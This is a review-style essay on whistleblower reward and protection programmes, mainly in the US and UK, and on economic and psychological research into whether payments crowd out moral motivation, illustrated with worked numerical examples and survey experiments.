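# Paying and Protecting Whistleblowers: Effects on People With Strong and Weak Moral Motivation

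## What whistleblower rewards, legal protections and moral motivation are

A whistleblower is a current or former insider of an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. A hospital clerk who tells prosecutors about false bills is one, and so is an engineer who tells a newspaper about a part she expects to fail. Tutton and Brand (2024) point out in *Corporate Whistleblowers and Financial Incentives* that insiders are often the only people in a position to raise the alarm. Most of the time they keep quiet, often for sensible reasons of self-protection. Governments have mainly tried to get more of them to speak by forbidding employers to punish whistleblowers and, in some cases, by also paying whistleblowers a share of whatever the wrongdoer has to hand over.

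Rewards and legal protections are both based on the assumption that people weigh the benefits of reporting against the harm it might do them. Many surely do, but some report because they could not live with having said nothing, and it is not obvious how a payment would affect them. It might give them the means to act on what they already believed. It might also turn an act of conscience into a transaction they want no part of, which is the worry behind much of the research. Finding out which happens, and to whom, requires distinguishing several things that people conflate in everyday talk about whistleblowing.

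### What people report, and to whom

An internal report goes to someone within the organisation, such as a manager or a compliance office. An external report goes to a regulator, a legislature, the press or the public. Many people make both. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, analysed a 2010 survey of US federal employees. In that survey, 1,764 people had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year and reported it to someone who could act on it. Of these, 1,405 reported only within their agency (which includes its own inspector general) and 359 reported outside it, though 272 of the 359 had also reported internally. Another 1,312 had seen such activity and reported it to nobody.

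The subject of a whistleblower's report matters just as much. Some whistleblowers report a breach of law, such as a false invoice or a misleading statement to investors. Others report a danger that breaks no law. Suppose an engineer is fairly sure that a valve will burst even though it meets every applicable standard. Her report may be worth more to the public than most fraud tips, but she can't receive a reward paid as a share of a fine, because without a violation there is no fine. An employee of an AI developer who thinks a system is dangerous may well be in the same position.

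### The two legal tools

Tutton and Brand cite four ways governments can encourage reporting, listed by the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel: protection from retaliation, a duty to report, liability for failing to report, and money. Protection and money concern conscience most directly here, because protection reduces the harm people risk by doing what seems right, while money adds a gain unrelated to right or wrong.

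The United States has two large programmes that combine rewards with legal protections. The older is the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government. Under Title 31 of the U.S. Code, a private person, called a relator, can sue the fraudster in the government's name in what is known as a *qui tam* suit. The relator files the complaint under seal, together with the evidence, and the defendant receives no copy for at least 60 days while the government decides whether to take over the case. If it does, the relator normally gets 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds, depending on how much he or she contributed. If it declines, the relator may continue alone, for 25 to 30 percent. The share is at most 10 percent if the suit rests mainly on information that was already public, and a relator convicted of taking part in the fraud gets nothing.

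These private suits have survived a serious constitutional challenge for now. On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument that relators are government officers who had not been properly appointed. The court sent two other constitutional objections back to the lower court, according to the National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo*.

The other programme belongs to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. The whistleblower gives the SEC information about a violation of securities law rather than suing anyone. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the SEC must pay the whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions it collects if the person came forward voluntarily, the information was original and led to a successful case, and the sanctions exceeded $1 million. A case that ends in a $900,000 penalty therefore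 earns the whistleblower nothing, while one that ends in a $2 million penalty earns at least $200,000 if the company pays in full. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) includes a whistleblower who had saved investigators a good deal of time but whose award came to nothing because the SEC had collected no money at the time of the order.

The SEC chooses a percentage within the 10 to 30 percent range based on how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. It reduces the award if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably or took part in the misconduct. Whistleblowers don't have to report internally first, but doing so can raise the percentage. Since December 2020, the SEC has also presumed an award of the full 30 percent when it expects the maximum award to be $5 million or less and the whistleblower neither delayed unreasonably nor took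 part in the misconduct.

Neither these criteria nor those of the False Claims Act include motive, so an accountant who reports out of conscience and a colleague who reports for the money are paid on the same terms for the same information.

Protection, by contrast, mostly takes effect after the whistleblower has been harmed. Both statutes forbid employers to dismiss, demote, threaten or harass people for lawful reporting, but the whistleblower must sue and win to get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. The SEC must also keep its informants' identities confidential, except in court proceedings and when sharing information with other authorities, and a person who acts through a lawyer can stay anonymous until payment. Congress defined a whistleblower in the SEC statute as someone who has given information to the SEC, so an employee who told only her manager must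 look to another law for protection. Neither ban was written for cases like the engineer's, where the valve is lawful.

### Who pays and who only protects

Most countries protect whistleblowers but don't pay them. The National Law Review's *Whistleblower bounties* names Canada and South Korea among the few that have followed the United States in paying. The best-documented refusal came from Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). Their staff visited the American agencies in autumn 2013, and in July 2014 the regulators advised Parliament against rewards, in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*.

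Their case was partly practical. No agency they visited had seen a significant rise in the number or quality of reports, and only a handful of people had qualified for an award since the American law came into force in 2010. Fewer than 1 percent of whistleblowing cases in Britain led to a fine, so very few whistleblowers would have received a share of one. They also feared that rewards would encourage malicious tips and attempts to entrap colleagues, make courts distrust witnesses who stood to gain money, and lead employees to bypass their firm's own reporting channels. Britain already protected whistleblowers under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which allows an employment tribunal to award unlimited compensation.

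The FCA and PRA added that whistleblowers wanted better protection for everyone, not large payments to a tiny minority. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who talk to a regulator that pays nothing are, almost by definition, willing to come forward without payment. The regulators were not hearing from people who would have come forward only for money.

British policy has since moved towards rewards. The tax authority can now pay 15 to 30 percent of the tax it collects when a tip brings in at least £1.5 million, according to Investment International's *HMRC homes in on tax evaders with launch of reward scheme* (2026). In October 2026 the government opened a consultation on rewards for people who report economic crime to the Serious Fraud Office. Mayer Brown's *Eye On Economic Crime* (2026) describes ministers as already in favour of such rewards.

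One of the regulators' objections in 2014 resembles the worry about conscience. They wrote that paying people for what was arguably their duty could undermine individuals' personal responsibility to report wrongdoing. They may have been thinking more of the duties in their own rulebooks than of anyone's feelings, and they cited no study on the point.

### How researchers measure moral motivation

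Moral motivation is the willingness to report wrongdoing because it seems right, apart from any payment. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they use proxies, which differ more than one would expect from their shared label.

The oldest measure is the moral reasoning test. Participants read a dilemma, and researchers score the kind of reasons they find important, with fear of punishment near the bottom of the scale and general principles near the top. Dungan and colleagues cite two studies in which high scorers were more likely to say they would report wrongdoing in a hypothetical case. But they also cite a 1991 field experiment on actual reporting, by Miceli, Dozier and Near, in which high scorers were less likely to report. Perhaps the tests measure skill at arguing about right and wrong, which a person can have without caring enough to act.

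Moral identity scales measure how much people care about being moral. Participants report how central being honest, fair or kind is to their sense of who they are, but people tend to flatter themselves. A third approach measures how outraged participants are by a particular offence, often after they read a vignette (a short hypothetical case). Outrage depends on the offence as well as the person, so the same nurse might count as strongly motivated in a study of a falsified drug trial and weakly motivated in a study of padded travel expenses.

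Then there is the weight that someone gives to fairness over loyalty. In earlier work the same three researchers had found that people who valued fairness more, relative to loyalty, were more willing to blow the whistle. In the federal survey they looked at agreement with statements such as "Making a difference in society means more to me than personal achievements". Among employees who had seen wrongdoing, each extra point on this five-point scale of concern for others multiplied the odds of having reported it by 1.32, the largest effect of the 14 factors they tested. Worry about harming colleagues or the agency lowered the odds, though this result became marginal once they allowed for how frequent and how costly the wrongdoing was. The employees answered after they had made their choice, and some may have described themselves to fit what they had done. (The researchers ran a second study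 partly for this reason.)

Loyalty is also a moral value, so someone who stays silent to protect her team may have a strong conscience but no moral motive to report. If a study classifies her as having "weak moral motivation", that label describes her view of reporting in this case, not her character.

The last measure is behaviour, specifically whether people report when no reward is on offer. This records what people did, but silence is hard to interpret. In an experiment by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and van Lange, which Dungan and colleagues cite, only 9.4 percent of participants blew the whistle when they had the chance. That doesn't show that the rest had no conscience, because some people stay silent out of fear and others because they doubt their evidence. What people say they would do and what they do also have different causes. In the federal survey, fear of reprisal was associated with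 lower stated willingness to report, but it did not predict who had reported.

Two studies of "moral people" can therefore include quite different individuals in that group. When their results disagree, how each study measured moral motivation is one of the first things to check.

### Crowding out, and what an average can hide

Crowding out is a loss of moral motivation caused by an offer of payment. This may happen partly through image motivation, the wish to be seen, by others or by oneself, as a good person. A whistleblower who stands to collect a million dollars can no longer be sure that anyone, including herself, will believe she did it for the victims. The offer also gives people a financial reason to report, so it backfires only if the loss of moral motivation outweighs that incentive.

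The balance could easily differ between people. In a hypothetical workforce, half the employees have strong moral motivation, half have weak, and all have seen the same fraud.

| | No reward | Reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong moral motivation | 60% report | 45% report | −15 points |
| Weak moral motivation | 10% report | 25% report | +15 points |

On average 35 percent report without the reward and 35 percent report with it. A study that looked only at the average would conclude that rewards do nothing, when in fact the reward has moved both groups a long way in opposite directions. The difference between the two changes is the interaction effect:

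(25 − 10) − (45 − 60) = 30 percentage points

Whether the reward increases reporting then depends on the make-up of the workforce. If four in five employees have strong moral motivation, the reward cuts reporting from 50 to 41 percent, but if only one in five does, the same reward raises it from 20 to 29 percent. A result from one profession may therefore not apply to another, even if people with equally strong moral motivation react the same way in both.

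An interaction effect does not prove crowding out, however. Suppose the reward raises reporting by 15 points in the weak group and by 2 points in the strong group. The reward may have reduced moral motivation in the strong group, with the money slightly more than making up for the loss. Or it may have left moral motivation intact and added little because most of the people it could have persuaded were going to report anyway. Both explanations fit the same reporting rates. A fall in reporting is much harder to explain without some loss of moral motivation, and it should be easiest to find when the reward is small, because a small reward does little to offset that loss.

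## What economic and psychological theory predicts

Economists usually begin with a simple rule that leaves crowding out aside. An employee who has seen wrongdoing reports it if

moral benefit + expected reward ≥ expected cost

The moral benefit is how much she values reporting because it seems right, including any guilt she avoids. The expected reward is the payment multiplied by her chance of getting it, so a 10 percent chance of $2 million counts as $200,000. The expected cost is calculated the same way, so a one-in-three chance of losing a job worth $300,000 to her counts as $100,000. The least realistic part of the rule is that all three must be measured on one scale, since few people could put a dollar value on the moral benefit.

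### Who responds to money and who to protection

If payment does not change the moral benefit of reporting, raising the expected reward by 5 has the same effect as cutting the expected cost by 5. Either change persuades people for whom the total benefit of reporting fell short of the cost by 5 or less. People with stronger moral motivation would have reported anyway, and people with a larger shortfall stay silent.

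Protection and rewards are rarely worth the same to a given person, because protection is worth most to people with a lot to lose. For example, an engineer might have a moral benefit of 60 from reporting and an expected cost of 100 because only one company in the country does her kind of work, while a temporary clerk has a moral benefit of 2 and an expected cost of 10. Protection that halves everyone's expected cost persuades the engineer to report (60 against 50) but not the clerk (2 against 5). An expected reward of 20 alone persuades the clerk (22 against 10) but not the engineer (80 against 100).

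Under this rule, anyone who has strong moral motivation but stays silent, like the engineer, must expect losses from reporting that outweigh that motivation. Protection helps these people most. Researchers could therefore find that protection works better on people with strong moral motivation, and money on people with weak moral motivation, even if money doesn't crowd out moral motivation.

Unlike a payment, protection can at most eliminate what an employee loses by reporting. An employee who regards informing on her team as a betrayal may have a negative moral benefit from reporting. She would then stay silent even with full protection, and only a payment could change her mind.

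### How payment could weaken moral motivation

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan attribute crowding out to a loss of autonomy. People like to feel that their actions are their own, and someone who reports because she thinks it right has that feeling. If an authority offers her money on conditions, she may feel that she is acting on its terms and find reporting less satisfying. This can happen even if nobody else knows she reported, so anonymity would not prevent it. The effect should depend on whether the offer feels controlling. An unexpected payment after the report cannot have weakened her motive for making it, but a legal duty to report might weaken that motive as much as an offer of money would.

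Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, look instead at what a good deed leads people to believe about the person who did it. In their model people value a good deed for the good it does, the money it brings and the impression it makes. Applied to a whistleblower, the value of reporting is

V + G × y − C + (reputation for public spirit) − (reputation for greed)

where V is how much she cares about doing this kind of good, G is how much she cares about money, y is the reward and C is the cost. Other people know the reward and see her report, but they cannot see V or G. Without a reward, her report tells them a good deal about V and nothing about G. With one, they learn only that V + G × y was high, and a greedy person can reach a high total too.

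If the two traits are unrelated and both follow a bell curve, the weight that observers give to public spirit when they explain her behaviour is

1 / (1 + θ²y²)

Here θ is the spread of greed in the population divided by the spread of public spirit. If people vary as much in greed as in public spirit, θ is 1. A reward of 1 (in the model's units) then halves the weight, a reward of 2 cuts it to a fifth, and a reward of 3 to a tenth.

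This weight cannot fall below zero, while the financial incentive keeps growing with the reward. If people care enough about their reputation, good deeds therefore become rarer over some range of rewards and more common again above it. The reward also changes who does them, since it attracts people who care about money and puts off some who care about the cause. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1973 study by William Upton in which payment attracted new blood donors but led regular unpaid donors to give less.

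Small rewards are especially risky in this model, but when the good deed costs people money, the dangerous reward is one that roughly makes up for the loss. This holds if people differ far more in greed than in public spirit and care even slightly about looking greedy. The intuition is that someone who loses money overall has clearly made a sacrifice, but anyone who comes out ahead may have acted for the profit. For a whistleblower who gives up $400,000 in salary, the dangerous reward would be about $400,000.

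Crowding out through reputation should also be worse when more people know about the report. Confidentiality should reduce it, but it removes the honour as well as the suspicion. Bénabou and Tirole mention a Swiss reform, studied by Patricia Funk, that let citizens vote by mail. Voting became easier, but neighbours could no longer see who had voted. Overall turnout did not rise, and in small communes it fell. A confidential hotline might similarly discourage employees who report partly to earn respect, though most whistleblowers probably have more to fear from colleagues than to gain.

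Secrecy does not protect a person's opinion of herself either. Bénabou and Tirole point out that people remember what they did better than why they did it, so they judge their own character partly by their past actions, and a reward can make those actions harder for them to interpret too.

Bénabou and Tirole had argued earlier, in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), that rewards can crowd out motivation because of what people infer from them. A manager, teacher or parent often knows more about a task than the person doing it, who may therefore take a large reward as a sign that the task is unpleasant or that their ability is in doubt. Bremzen, Khokhlova and colleagues tested this idea in a laboratory experiment, *Bad News* (2011). Most participants correctly took a high reward as a sign of a difficult task, although the money also motivated them directly.

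In their 2006 paper, Bénabou and Tirole wrote that this explanation does not suit voting or giving blood, where the organiser has no such private knowledge. Whistleblowing may be different. A regulator has seen many whistleblowers lose their jobs, so a first-time whistleblower, who has not, could reasonably take a promise of millions as a warning. The warning would make her expect worse consequences from reporting but leave her moral motivation intact. Researchers who only counted reports could not distinguish this effect from a loss of motivation. If such warnings put people off, a fixed percentage written into law decades ago should do less harm than a sum the regulator has just chosen.

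Some people may think it wrong to take money for hurting someone. They might report a colleague for free, because they think the harm this prevents justifies the harm to him, but refuse to do it for $500. They object to the exchange itself, so unlike the worry about reputation, their objection doesn't depend on anyone misreading their motives. It should disappear when a report hurts nobody. *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin 2021) tested this prediction among Afghan school employees by varying whether reports could lead to punishment. The objection should also be weaker when the sanction falls on a large company than when it falls on a colleague.

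A reward could also strengthen moral motivation. By paying whistleblowers, a government may persuade employees that society supports them and that reporting is a service rather than a betrayal. Fiorin considers a narrower version, in which an offer convinces employees that the government is serious about the problem. Either way, reporting should rise even among employees who could not collect a reward, such as those whose case is too small for an SEC award. The effect would depend heavily on how much whistleblowers care what the public thinks of them, which Butler, Serra and Spagnolo have tested in the laboratory.

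### A worked example

How much crowding out matters depends on numbers that nobody knows, but an invented example can illustrate the possibilities. In this example, 100 employees have seen the same fraud. Reporting it would give 20 of them a moral benefit of 12, 30 a moral benefit of 7 and 50 a moral benefit of 3, but each would lose 10 by reporting. With no policy, only the 20 with a moral benefit of 12 report.

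Now suppose that any payment, however small, cuts each person's moral benefit by 70 percent: from 12 to 3.6, from 7 to 2.1, and from 3 to 0.9.

| Policy | Reports without crowding out | Reports if payment removes 70% of moral benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Protection that cuts the cost to 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Expected reward of 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Expected reward of 5 | 50 | 0 |
| Expected reward of 10 | 100 | 100 |
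| Protection and an expected reward of 2 | 100 | 20 |
| Protection and an expected reward of 5 | 100 | 100 |

With crowding out, a reward of 2 stops all 20 people who would have reported for nothing from reporting, because even their remaining moral motivation (3.6) plus the reward comes to only 5.6, which is less than the cost of 10. They report again once the reward reaches 6.4. More people report than with no policy once it reaches 7.9, and everyone reports once it reaches 9.1.

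This result depends on the assumed 70 percent. If payment removed a third of the moral benefit or less, the reward of 2 would leave the original 20 reporting, as it does without crowding out. The assumption doesn't change the result for the reward of 10, which covers the whole cost, so even an employee with no moral motivation left would report. The example also assumes that a tiny payment reduces the moral benefit as much as a huge one. That assumption fits an objection to taking any money for harm better than it fits Bénabou and Tirole's model, in which the damage to reputation depends on the size of the reward.

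Adding a reward to existing protection can reduce or increase reporting, depending on the size of the reward. Under the 70 percent assumption, if a government already protects whistleblowers, adding a reward of 2 cuts the number of reports from 50 to 20. Adding a reward of 5 leads everyone to report, whereas no one would report if the same reward were offered without protection. Protection reduces the amount that money has to make up, so a much smaller reward is enough to outweigh the damage that the reward does.

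### What the best policy depends on

This section has so far treated moral benefit as a single number, but people report without payment for different reasons. Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, modelled unpaid employees who report to clear their conscience, to do what is best for society, or to make their employer suffer. The motive they assumed changed how severely an authority should punish the wrongdoers it catches through whistleblowers, and how readily it should act on tips. In general, it was best neither to impose the highest possible penalty nor to pursue tips routinely, even if pursuing them cost nothing.

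That seems odd until one imagines how each employee might react to a higher penalty. The one who wants to make her employer suffer becomes keener to report, whether or not her allegation is sound. The one who wants what is best for society may go quiet if a huge fine would close the plant and put 500 people out of work. The one who wants a clear conscience may not mind either way, because she gets what she needs by telling someone. (This illustration only shows why motives could matter and isn't taken from their model.)

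Givati (2016), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, modeled how large a reward should be. In the model, an employer decides whether to break the law, and an employee decides whether to report it, which brings the employee some personal harm. The employee can also make a false report, which has some chance of success. As the harm from reporting increases, the best reward at first increases too, because otherwise employees would stop reporting and employers would stop worrying about being reported. Past a certain point, however, the best reward is zero, because reporting harms whistleblowers so much that society is better off tolerating the violations.

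The risk of false reports has a similar effect. If false reports sometimes succeed, employers have less reason to stay honest, because they may suffer anyway. The authority can offset this by paying larger rewards, so that people are more likely to report real violations. But if false reports succeed too often, a reward large enough to deter employers would also attract too many false reports, and the authority should pay nothing. If they rarely succeed, rewards are better than hiring police and investigators, because a reward only transfers money, while an investigation uses up people's time.

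Givati's result about the personal harm whistleblowers suffer is a reason to protect them before paying them. Where retaliation is so severe that the best reward is zero, protection could reduce the harm enough for a reward to make sense again. In the model in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017), severe retaliation is instead a reason for larger rewards, together with tougher sanctions for fraudulent reports. They add that courts must be accurate enough to tell true reports from false ones, so reward programmes won't work in countries with weak legal institutions.

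In *Of Snitches and Riches*, Givati (2017) looked for the smallest reward that would deter employers from breaking the law. He concluded that a minor offence may need a larger reward than a serious one. Suppose a serious fraud gains the employer 6 and carries a fine of 20, while a minor one gains 3 and carries a fine of 5. A 30 percent chance of paying the fine is enough to cancel out the gain from the serious fraud, but the minor one requires a 60 percent chance, so more people must be willing to report it. Givati also thought that a young employee of a start-up might need a larger reward than someone about to retire from a car maker, because the younger employee has more future earnings to lose. The SEC's and the US tax authority's rules for setting awards mentioned none of the factors he identified.

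Givati's reasoning also implies that conscientious employees need smaller rewards, if the moral benefit of reporting is subtracted from its personal cost. An authority that pays everyone on the same terms will then pay many conscientious employees more than it needed to. This may be unavoidable, since anyone can claim to have a conscience.

### How costly lawsuits may screen out weak claims

Honest employees can also cause trouble by reporting on weak evidence, because an authority often cannot tell a strong tip from a weak one without investigating. Casey and Niblett (2014), in *Noise Reduction*, argue that whistleblowers should therefore bear some burden for reporting. In their hypothetical example, 1,000 firms hold government contracts, and 100 of them could each gain $6 million by cheating. A cheating firm pays $20 million if the government catches it. The government can afford 50 investigations,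 so if it picks firms at random, a cheating firm has a 5 percent chance of being caught and an expected penalty of $1 million. All 100 firms cheat because this is less than the $6 million they gain.

Employees know more than the government does. Some have strong evidence, which always proves correct, and others have only a rumour, which proves correct one time in ten. Reporting costs either kind of employee $250,000, and a whistleblower receives a share of the $20 million if the case succeeds.

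| Whistleblower's share | Expected reward with strong evidence | Expected reward with a rumour | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200,000 | $20,000 | Nobody |
| 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | Only employees with strong evidence |
| 25% | $5 million | $500,000 | Everyone |

Employees with strong evidence start to report when the share passes 1.25 percent, and those with a rumour start above 12.5 percent. Suppose half of the cheating firms employ someone with strong evidence. At a 10 percent share, the government receives 50 good tips and can investigate them all. The expected penalty for cheating rises to $10 million, and no firm cheats.

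With a 25 percent reward, many people report rumours. If the government receives, say, 100 good tips and 400 bad ones, it can investigate only one in ten. Each cheat then has a 10 percent chance of being penalised, so the expected penalty is $2 million. Casey and Niblett give $4 million, apparently because they use the share of investigations that find fraud instead of the share of cheats caught. Cheating is profitable at either figure, so the larger reward brings the fraud back.

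Protection can have the same effect. If it cuts the cost of reporting from $250,000 to $100,000, employees who have heard only a rumour will report for any share above 5 percent, so the 10 percent reward is no longer low enough to stop them. Casey and Niblett therefore worry about the SEC's programme, which offers large rewards and lets people submit tips easily and anonymously. Harry Markopolos spent nine years warning the SEC about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and they blame the SEC's failure to act on the crude criteria that an agency with too many tips uses to choose which ones to pursue.

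A cost that falls only on whistleblowers who fail separates weak claims from strong ones much better than a cost that falls on everybody. Suppose losing costs an extra $300,000. An employee with a rumour has a 90 percent chance of losing, so her expected cost rises by $270,000, from $250,000 to $520,000. Even the 25 percent share, worth $500,000 to her, no longer covers it. An employee with strong evidence always wins in this example, so the extra cost doesn't affect her.

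*Qui tam* lawsuits under the False Claims Act impose burdens of roughly this kind. Relators have to find a lawyer, set out their evidence for a judge and persuade the Justice Department to take over. If the department joins the case, it pays the remaining costs. Relators who carry on alone pay their own, and if they lose, a court can sometimes make them pay the other side's as well. By September 2009, 95 percent of the cases the government joined had ended in a win or settlement, compared with 6 percent of the 3,920 it had declined, according to figures from David Kwok that Casey and Niblett cite. This suggests that the department can recognise a strong case, though Casey and Niblett admit that it may also just be good at litigation.

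The argument relies on whistleblowers knowing how strong their evidence is and not minding risk. Many people would turn down even a good chance of $2 million if failure could cost them their house, so expensive lawsuits may drive away cautious employees with excellent evidence. They also drive away employees with little money. Casey and Niblett accept that where conscience matters more than money, it may be better to cut whistleblowers' costs and pay them little or nothing, if people who report out of conscience tend to have stronger evidence. They doubt that conscience matters much in finance. They also quote the legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom, who argues that tax, securities and procurement fraud arouse so little moral disapproval that payments have little moral motivation to crowd out.

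Moral motivation can keep employees from reporting weak evidence if they care about exposing real fraud, but not if they care only about having told someone. Suppose the employee in Casey and Niblett's example, where reporting costs $250,000, values reporting at $300,000, but only if the fraud turns out to be real. She reports strong evidence without any reward, because $300,000 exceeds the cost. She keeps a rumour to herself, because a one-in-ten chance that the fraud is real makes reporting worth only $30,000 to her. If she instead values having told someone at $300,000, whether or not the fraud is real, she reports the rumour too, even with no reward.

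## Survey experiments with hypothetical cases

How much a reward achieves depends on how many people would report without one and how many of those the offer would deter. Records of real cases can't be used to estimate either number, because they contain only people who came forward. Many researchers have therefore used vignettes, in which participants read about wrongdoing at an imaginary employer, learn what the law offers whistleblowers, and say how likely they would be to report. If researchers randomly assign which law each participant reads about, a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the law. Researchers can also measure the moral motivation of people who would keep quiet.

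In 35 papers published between 2006 and 2023, money was the most studied incentive, and it usually made people more willing to report. Exceptions include two well-known experiments in which offering rewards reduced reporting, one when the rewards were small and the other when the frauds were too minor to earn a reward.

### Rewards, protections, duties and fines compared

Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, compared the four legal tools on their list in a series of survey experiments with a representative panel of more than 2,000 US employees. They wrote eight versions of the law:

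| Incentive | On its own | With a legal duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| Low reward | yes | yes |
| High reward | yes | yes |
| Protection from retaliation | yes | yes |
| Fine for staying silent | no | yes |
| No further incentive | no | yes |

Where people felt no moral imperative to report, the low reward was the least effective tool, leading to less intended reporting than protection or a duty to report. Most participants also did not see reporting for a low reward as good citizenship. Feldman and Lobel concluded that, for offences most people find morally offensive, money was unnecessary and could even reduce reporting, and that a duty to report might be enough.

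Crowding out is an odd explanation for the first of these results, because people who feel no moral imperative have little moral motivation to lose. A small sum may simply be a weaker incentive than protection or duties. Comparing a low reward with protection can't show which explanation is right, because every version of the law included some incentive, and a low reward that works less well than protection might still work better than no incentive.

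None of the eight versions combined a reward with protection, so the experiment can't show what a reward would add in countries that already protect whistleblowers.

Responses also depended on the offence. In *Women and Whistleblowing*, Tilton (2018) used the survey to consider a proposed New York law on financial fraud. She notes that such fraud provoked a weaker ethical reaction than other misconduct, and that money mattered much more when people regarded the misconduct as minor. This fits Engstrom's view that people have little moral motivation to report financial fraud, so payments have little to crowd out. Seriousness also affects reporting when no money is offered. In Granville King's study of nurses, which Tilton cites, participants were more inclined to tell a supervisor about a colleague who gave a patient the wrong medicine than about one who did not wash her hands between patients.

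Moral motivation in this sense is closer to outrage at a particular offence than to a lasting trait. Money may do more to encourage people to report padded invoices than poisoned food, but that does not mean two accountants who see the same padded invoices will respond differently to money because one has a stronger conscience.

Men cared significantly more than women about the size of the reward, while women cared more about protection and the legal duty to report. Women in the survey were also more ethically motivated, so part of this gender difference may be a difference between people with strong and weak moral motivation. Women may also value protection more because they expect more retaliation, whatever their moral motivation. Feldman and Lobel cite a 2008 study by Michael Rehg and colleagues in which female whistleblowers suffered more retaliation than male ones. Tilton suggests that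 a legal duty could lead more women to report, but she wants research on women in finance before anyone drafts such a law.

The participants overwhelmingly believed that they would report for ethical reasons and that other people would report for external rewards. Women held this belief less strongly and had more faith in the ethics of other women. Money influenced participants' answers more than they thought, and moral concern influenced them less.

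This makes it risky to ask people directly whether money would sway them. It also makes the fear behind image motivation realistic, since colleagues will probably assume that a whistleblower who accepts a reward reported for the money.

### Frauds too small to earn a reward

Many programmes, including the SEC's, pay only for large cases. The US tax authority pays only if at least $2 million is in dispute, according to ASIS's *Whistleblowing* (2018), an article for security managers. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* (Berger, Perreault and Wainberg, 2017) tested how such thresholds affect the reporting of cases that fall below them. Participants, including accountants and auditors, read a vignette about the discovery of a fraud. In some circumstances, a reward programme led to less reporting than no programme.

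Under the economists' simple rule, a programme should not affect the reporting of frauds below the reward threshold. The expected reward is zero with or without the programme, and there is no obvious reason for the moral benefit or expected cost of reporting to change. If reporting falls anyway, the programme must have changed something besides the money. These frauds are useful for detecting crowding out because there is no reward to offset a loss of moral motivation.

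Berger and colleagues attribute their result to a loss of moral motivation, roughly as in the following example. An employee finds $300,000 in false invoices. Without a reward programme, she asks herself whether she can live with keeping quiet. With one, she may first check whether the case qualifies, and once she is thinking about payment, an unpaid report no longer seems worth making.

Other explanations are possible. She may take the threshold as a sign that the government doesn't consider $300,000 serious, or that nobody will read her report. She may also decide to wait until the fraud is large enough to qualify. Iwasaki, a legal scholar who has studied rewards and internal reporting, sees this as a danger of the SEC's threshold. If she is waiting, she would tell a researcher that she wouldn't report now, even though she intends to report later. Any of these reactions would prevent or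 delay reports of small frauds, but only a loss of moral motivation is crowding out.

A threshold can make a programme look better than it is. In an invented example, employees discover 100 frauds, 80 of them too small to meet the threshold. Without a programme, they would report half of the large frauds and half of the small ones. With it, they report 70 percent of the large frauds (14 instead of 10) but only 40 percent of the small ones (32 instead of 40), so the total falls from 50 to 46. The agency may well collect more money, because large frauds bring in more, and its annual report would then show a success.

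Removing the threshold would not necessarily solve the problem, because a share of a small sanction is a small reward, and small rewards did badly in Feldman and Lobel's survey.

### Measuring the person instead of the offence

A more direct approach is to measure people's moral character and see who responds to money. Xu and Ziegenfuss did this with internal auditors in 2008, using a test of moral reasoning. Cash made the auditors more willing to report wrongdoing, especially those with lower scores.

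More of the high scorers might have reported anyway, so this interaction effect does not prove crowding out. Moral reasoning tests are also a doubtful measure of conscience, as the field experiment by Miceli, Dozier and Near showed.

Iwasaki (2025), in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, classified participants by how they chose to divide gains between themselves and another person in six situations. Those who gave enough weight to the other person's share counted as prosocial, and nearly all the rest as individualistic, meaning that they mostly looked after their own share.

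The same participants read a vignette in which they were an assistant manager at a car maker. The plant is illegally releasing new cars without a device that reduces harmful gases, and their supervisor has done nothing about it. They can tell the compliance department at once. They can also tell the regulator, but gathering enough evidence will take about four weeks, and the pollution may get worse in the meantime. They have a spouse and two children, and may suffer retaliation if the supervisor finds out.

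Iwasaki recruited US adults through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks in January 2020 and paid them 60 cents for about six minutes' work. Of the 474 participants, 315 passed the comprehension and attention checks.

| | Prosocial (216 people) | Individualistic (99 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Would probably report internally | 87.0% | 72.7% |
| Would probably report externally | 80.6% | 63.6% |
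| Would always report internally first, even if it cost them a reward | 61.1% | 45.5% |

A person's generosity in a few simple choices therefore predicted whether they would report illegal pollution. The relationship was about as strong as those earlier research had found for age and closeness to the wrongdoer.

Participants then chose how large a reward would make them report to the regulator. Of the 78 who would not have reported without a reward, 57 (73 percent) said they would for $200,000. Prosocial and individualistic participants chose similar amounts, which suggests that money may work equally well on both groups.

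However, the percentages in the table imply that only 42 prosocial and 36 individualistic participants needed persuading, so the study could have missed even a fairly large difference between the two groups. The wording is a bigger problem, because participants had to choose among nine amounts, from under $50,000 to $2 million or more, with no option for people whom an offer of money would put off.

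The 237 participants who would have reported to the regulator for nothing are the ones who matter for crowding out. Some of them might have refused to do it for money, but they had no way to say so. If the offer had put off 57 of them, about one in four, it would have cancelled out the entire gain. Iwasaki deliberately set crowding out aside because earlier studies had found it only under certain conditions and had proposed remedies. The experiment is therefore no evidence against crowding out.

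Money may also help conscientious people to act. Iwasaki cites a 2011 survey of employees by the Ethics Resource Center, an American research organisation. About 60 percent of those whose finances had become more secure over the previous two years said they would report misconduct externally, compared with about 40 percent of those whose finances had become less secure. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but it is plausible that some people want to report and can't afford to. For them, a reward would work much like protection if they could count on getting it.

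### Whether external rewards reduce internal reporting

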